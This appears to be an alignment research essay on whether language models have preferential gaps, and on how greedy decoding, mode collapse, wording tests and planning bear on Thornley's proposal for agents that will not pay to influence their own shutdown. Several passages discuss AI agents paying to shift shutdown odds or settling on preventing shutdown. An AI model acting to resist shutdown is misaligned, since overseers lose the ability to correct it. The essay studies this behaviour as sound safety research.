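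Suppose that lottery X leads to one of the outcomes X₁, X₂ and so on, and that the agent lacks a preference between any two of them. Lottery Y leads to one of Y₁, Y₂ and so on, with different probabilities. All the probabilities in both lotteries are above zero. If the agent prefers at least one X outcome to its Y counterpart, and in every other pair either prefers the X outcome or is indifferent, then it prefers X to Y, however the probabilities differ.

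Thornley argues that competent agents would satisfy this principle. Bribing the server makes as little sense as turning down a free choice and then paying to bias a coin. Training should also discourage such bribes. A coffee-fetching robot's owner has no reason to object if it picks at random between two identical cups, but it wastes the owner's money if it pays the barista to hand over the cup on the right.

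The principle implies that an agent without a preference will not pay to shift the odds, but not that an agent with a preference will pay. When greedy decoding turns a near-tie into a fixed choice, we therefore lose one reason to expect the agent not to pay, but have no new evidence that it will. According to the June figures for Qwen3-8B, greedy decoding would have fixed the model's choice of shutdown time and almost entirely stopped it from paying to influence shutdown.

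Consistent choices may also lack the motivation that usually comes with a preference in people. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the seven models whose choices fitted a single scale well also did writing tasks, such as essays and translations. The prompts described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other language models, which judged the work without knowing the outcomes, preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead added a plea for a strong performance to the prompt, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were able to do better.

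This weakens the link between choosing an outcome and working for it, but it doesn't help identify preferential gaps. The models made no extra effort even for outcomes they ranked far above others, so a lack of effort cannot show that a particular fixed choice began as a near-tie.

### How much randomness is enough

Taken literally, the behavioural definition gives strange results for language models. Leaving rounding aside, a model has a preference between any two options at temperature zero, but no preferences at any higher temperature without truncation, because every answer then keeps some probability. A model that chose a good report over a poor one 999,999 times in a million would lack a preference between them, and so would fail the part of POST that requires preferences between trajectories of the same length.

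The definition needs a threshold. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) uses a rule that Peter Fishburn introduced in 1978. An option counts as chosen if its probability is at least a fraction λ of the most likely option's probability. When both options in a pair count as chosen, we can say that the agent lacks a preference between them.

| Split between A and B | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.001 |
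|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | A | both | both | both |
| 70 to 30 | A | A | both | both |
| 95 to 5 | A | A | A | both |
| 99.99 to 0.01 | A | A | A | A |

At λ = 1, the rule gives the same result as greedy decoding. Ok and Tserenjigmid see no general reason to favour any one value of λ, so they compare patterns of choice across all of them. Under the rule, a model that splits 52 to 48 at a temperature of 1 has no preference until the temperature falls below about 0.115 if λ = 0.5, or about 0.035 if λ = 0.1. The temperature at which the preference appears is therefore partly a matter of convention.

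A threshold can also create the appearance of a gap. Suppose a model's choices follow a single Bradley–Terry scale, with B halfway between A and A+. If the model chooses A+ over A 95 per cent of the time, it chooses A+ over B, and B over A, 81 per cent of the time. If we count a choice as a preference only when its probability is above 90 per cent, the model prefers A+ to A but seems to have no preference between B and either of them. This looks like a preferential gap, although the scale ranks all three options.

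Researchers can avoid this mistake by requiring both comparisons with B to be near-ties. If A+ beats A 99 per cent of the time on a single Bradley–Terry scale, at least one of the comparisons with B must split 91 to 9 or wider.

### Picking without preferring

On other accounts, a preferential gap can remain even when the choice is fixed. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes between the options an agent's preferences permit, the options they require and the option the agent takes. Petersen illustrates this with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But the mule still does not prefer the hay, and its preferences permitted either choice. In the discussion below the article, Petersen adds that an agent with such a gap might even end up choosing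 the same option every time.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser made a similar distinction in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). They used "choosing" for selections based on a preference, and "picking" for selections between options to which a person is indifferent. A shopper who takes one of several identical tins of soup is picking. The term can also cover selections made under a preferential gap, since a person with a gap has no preference to act on either. A shopper who always takes the tin on the left is predictable, but doesn't necessarily prefer that tin. Greedy decoding could work in a similar way, with a small lead in probability settling the selection as the tin's position does for the shopper.

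This distinction is hard to apply to a model from its answers alone. A shopper can say that the tins are all the same to them, though people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons. Petersen's test is to improve one permissible option and see whether the other remains permissible, but a greedy answer shows only which option the model took. A researcher with access to the probabilities could use Fishburn's rule as a rough guide to which options are permissible, but would again have to choose λ.

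Chawla and colleagues include a kind of picking in their statistical model, because language models sometimes state that they are choosing at random. For each of a model's underlying rankings, they assume that a share α of choices are fair coin flips and that the rest follow the ranking:

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B))),

where θ is an option's score in that ranking. This cannot identify particular pairs on which the model picks, because α is the same for all pairs. If one ranking makes the model choose A+ over A 99 per cent of the time, α can be at most 2 per cent, even if the model always picks at random between A and B.

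John Wentworth objected in the same discussion that the difference between required and actual choices does not matter for shutdown. He argued that people need to know what an agent will do, and that an agent that arbitrarily settles on preventing shutdown is no safer than one that prefers to prevent it. Petersen replied that permissibility is only one part of the proposal, and that Thornley's other conditions are meant to stop the agent from interfering.

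Petersen also argued that a single choice does not reliably predict later ones, because an agent whose preferences permit both A and B may take A today and B next time. This argument is weaker for a greedily decoded model, which will take A again whenever it gets the same prompt. It still applies if the prompt changes, because a new wording may make B more likely than A.

### Staying with the status quo

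Other writers say that an agent lacks a preference between A and B if it keeps whichever one it already has. For example, someone who works as a lawyer turns down a career in music, but would have turned down law if they had started as a musician. These choices can be deterministic, so a greedily decoded model could show a preferential gap in this sense.

An experimenter would have to vary what the model starts with and what it may take instead. If B+ is a slightly improved version of B, an agent with a gap should respond as follows:

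| Starts with | Offered instead | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | accepts |
| B | B+ | accepts |
| A | B+ | refuses |
| B | A+ | refuses |

A uniform reluctance to swap cannot explain all four responses. If the options lie on a single scale and the agent swaps only when it gains more than some amount b, then its swaps from A to A+ and from B to B+ together gain more than 2b. The swaps from A to B+ and from B to A+ have the same total gain, because they start and end with the same options. At least one of them must therefore gain more than b, so the agent would not have refused both.

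The agent might be more reluctant to change careers than to accept a raise. That could also explain the four responses, and it may be hard to distinguish from a preferential gap. The test also can't be used when there is no status quo, as when a student asks which of two careers to begin.

### The weights or the whole system

Suppose two companies run a language model with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which give music a 52 per cent chance of being chosen and law 48 per cent. One company samples at a temperature of 1, while the other decodes greedily and so always gets music. If the agent consists of the weights and the decoder together, the companies are running different agents, and only the second company's agent prefers music. If the agent is the weights alone, both companies are running the same agent with the same preferences, and the second company's users cannot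 see the near-tie.

The behavioural definition fits the whole system more naturally than the weights alone, because the weights produce probabilities and a decoder has to turn them into a choice. The whole system also matters when we ask whether a deployed agent will resist shutdown. But a researcher who wants to know what training has done to a model, or how it would behave with a different decoder, has good reason to study the weights.

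The distinction also affects how easily someone could restore the near-tie. The second company only has to switch to sampling, but sampling would hardly help after mode collapse.

The final probabilities also aren't enough to work out what temperature would reverse the collapse. A split of 99.97 to 0.03 could have started as 52 to 48, with training multiplying the log-odds by about 100, or as 80 to 20, with training multiplying them by about six. A developer who kept the earlier weights could compare the two versions, but other people usually could not. It is therefore more natural to call a gap lost after mode collapse than after greedy decoding.

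### What one prompt cannot show

Suppose an experimenter can see only greedy answers to one form of question, such as "Which career is better, law or music?" The model answers "music", and still does when the legal career pays $1,000 or $2,000 more. A preferential gap would explain why the raises make no difference, but so would a strong preference for music.

Making the musical career slightly worse doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. If the model still answers "music", that answer also fits both. If it switches to law, it behaves as though it had a narrow preference for music.

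More comparisons would not show whether the preferential gap is lost, because strict preferences can explain any transitive record of greedy choices in a fixed format, even if every choice began as a near-tie.

### Changing the wording

An experimenter can learn more by varying the wording of a question and the order of its options. Small changes should often change the winner if two options are nearly tied, but not if the model strongly prefers one of them. Improving one option then helps to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

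Suppose there are 200 versions of each question, made from 100 wordings with the options in both orders. Each version shifts the model's log-odds by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, and the decoder picks the more probable option. The improvements are small but clear, so A+ beats A in 198 of the 200 versions, and B+ beats B equally often. In the table's preferential gap, an improvement shifts the log-odds between A and B by only a tenth of the curve's standard deviation. The table's two preferences for B favor it by one and five standard deviations.

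| | Versions with A over B | Versions with A+ over B | Versions with A over B+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential gap | 100 | 108 | 92 |
| Indifference | 100 | 198 | 2 |
| Narrow preference for B | 32 | 182 | 0 |
| Wide preference for B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With 200 independent versions, a count near 100 has a standard error of about seven. The experimenter could not reliably detect the change from 100 to 108 but would almost certainly detect a change from 100 to 198. Real wordings resemble each other, so the true error would probably be larger.

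Greedy decoding does not interfere with this test, and neither does sharpening that multiplies all the log-odds by the same number, because the leading option in each wording stays ahead. The test could therefore reveal a near-tie even in a model that gives one answer 99.97 per cent of the time to each wording. But if training has raised the probability of the same answer in every wording, the leading option will no longer change between wordings. The model's choices would then look the same as those of a model with a strong preference, and its behaviour would give little support to the claim that it still has a gap.

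Earlier experiments suggest that models differ in this respect. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, changes in presentation reversed many choices by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku but none by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study did not combine these changes with small improvements to the patients, so the reversals could reflect either a preferential gap or indifference.

A habit of always answering "A", whichever option has that label, could look like a gap, because swapping the options would produce an even split with or without an improvement. A very strong habit can be detected because it also produces an even split between A+ and A. A weaker habit may allow A+ to beat A in both orders and still decide the comparisons with B. The experimenter should therefore improve A and B in turn, as in the table. If this weaker habit is equally strong for every pair and the options lie on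 a single scale, it cannot produce an even split both between A+ and B and between A and B+.

The wordings also have to mean the same thing. An experimenter can check this with pairs that have an obvious answer, since the same option should win under every wording.

A more serious problem is that wording may affect some comparisons more than others. Suppose it affects the choice between law and music ten times as strongly as the choice between two legal careers. Then even if the options lie on a single scale, with law and music level, a raise would increase law's count only from 100 to 118. This would look like a preferential gap, but someone who believed the model had a single ranking could still attribute the pattern to noise.

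Chawla and colleagues asked about every pair of options in four wordings and both orders, with random labels. Eight versions are too few to estimate how often the winner changes, because the standard error near an even split would be about 18 percentage points. Repeating the design with many more wordings, and with improved versions of the options, would directly test whether a fixed choice means the preferential gap is lost.

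### Whether an advanced AI would have preferential gaps

Some critics doubt that advanced AI systems would have preferential gaps at all. In an online discussion of whether such systems must have complete preferences, one critic considered a system that chooses between A and B at even odds, and between A+ and B at even odds, but always chooses A+ over A. The critic thought this pattern unlikely unless someone had deliberately programmed it, because a capable system should think harder about which option is more valuable when the choice is important and thinking takes little computation. For example, it could work out whether it values a Fabergé egg more than a lost wedding album.

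One possible reply is that a model trained to predict human choices needs no special instruction to choose at random. If people split evenly between law and music, still split evenly after a small raise in one of them, and nearly always take the better-paid of two legal careers, a good predictor will learn all three patterns. People also seem to have preferential gaps even though they are intelligent and sometimes think for a long time about choosing a career.

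This reply is strongest for models that have only been pretrained. Later training can reward a model for settling on one answer, and a system that pursues its own goals may have no reason to copy human indecision. But more thought will not necessarily remove a gap. If Chang is right that two careers may not be equally good even when neither is better, careful thinking could confirm that there is no ranking.

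The mathematics of training also leaves the question open. Thornley points out that when an agent cannot always tell what state it is in, every optimal policy may be stochastic. This is why DReST hides the agent's earlier choices from it. The critic may be right that preferential gaps would rarely survive ordinary training, but developers can design training that favours them.

### Exploiting an arbitrary ranking

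If greedy decoding gives a model a transitive ranking that does not change, no one can exploit the model through a series of swaps, even if the ranking is arbitrary. Each swap the model accepts gives it an option it ranks higher, so it can never return to one it gave up.

A fixed ranking can protect a model from a loss that random choice allows. An agent that accepts each swap at even odds has a 25 per cent chance of trading A+, an improved version of A, for B and then B for A, which leaves it worse off. A greedily decoded model could make both swaps only if it chose B over A+ and A over B. If its choices are transitive, it would then also choose A over A+, so a transitive model that reliably chooses A+ over A won't make both swaps.

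*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences force on it from losses that they only permit. The random agent's preferences only permit the loss, but a greedily decoded model with cyclic choices will make its losing swaps every time if the fees are small enough.

How often this could happen in practice is unclear. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that models' choices between pairs were often contested or even cyclic. The cycle that Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B was about whom a runaway car should hit, so it involved nothing a trader could sell. The inconsistencies that remained when they fixed the wording and order could also be milder than full cycles.

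Even a model with a transitive ranking may be exploitable if the ranking changes with the wording. A trader could find one wording in which the model chooses B over A and another in which it chooses A over B, and charge a small fee for each swap. If the model has a strong position bias and always takes the option listed first, the trader only has to list the new item first each time. The 2024 study found that the models it tested generally gave different answers when the order of the two options changed. A choice that changes with the wording may therefore be both evidence of a near-tie and a weakness that others can exploit.

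An agent can protect itself by remembering the options it has given up, or by making a plan at the start and keeping to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Thornley notes that some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational because it makes an agent's present preferences depend on the past. He replies that someone building an agent only needs resolute choice to be possible.

### When planning settles the choice

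Planning can turn preferential gaps into fixed choices, which Petersen calls trammelling. Suppose an agent has to choose between a legal career and a job in music, and knows that choosing music will later give it the chance to move to a better-paid legal career. It has a preferential gap between music and each version of law. If it plans ahead, it will always start with music, because starting with law could leave it with the ordinary legal career when the better-paid one was available. Someone who saw only this first choice would think the agent preferred music to law.

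An earlier choice can also fix a later one. If an agent turned down the better-paid legal career for music and then unexpectedly gets an offer of the ordinary legal career, it should refuse, because accepting would leave it with something worse than what it turned down. It then behaves as though it preferred music to the ordinary legal career, although without that history it could have chosen either.

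*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that this effect is limited. Petersen's rule allows an agent to follow any plan its preferences permit, unless another available plan was strictly better. If the agent knows every choice it will face, the rule keeps every plan that was permissible at the start. If it meets unforeseen choices among only familiar options, its selection among the permissible ones also remains arbitrary.

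When new options appear unexpectedly, some preferential gaps can turn into fixed choices, but not all of them can. Petersen divides the options into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. If there are no chance events, and preference and comparability are both transitive, the choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups. For example, an agent that could compare different salaries within law, music and medicine, but could not compare the three careers with one another, would still choose arbitrarily among at least three options.

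Wentworth was not persuaded, arguing that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the trammelling has happened all at once. Petersen replied that the agent would still behave differently from one with complete preferences if it faced the same options again. An agent that took B from a set containing A, A+ and B might take A+ the next time, which it would not do if it strictly preferred B.

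A greedily decoded model would take B again. Its choice may also not depend on earlier or later options, whereas a trammelled agent refuses the ordinary legal career because it once turned down a better one. An experimenter could test for this difference by offering music and the ordinary legal career in a new conversation, without mentioning the better-paid job. The trammelled agent would be free to choose either. If greedy decoding or mode collapse had fixed the choice, the model would probably still give the same answer.
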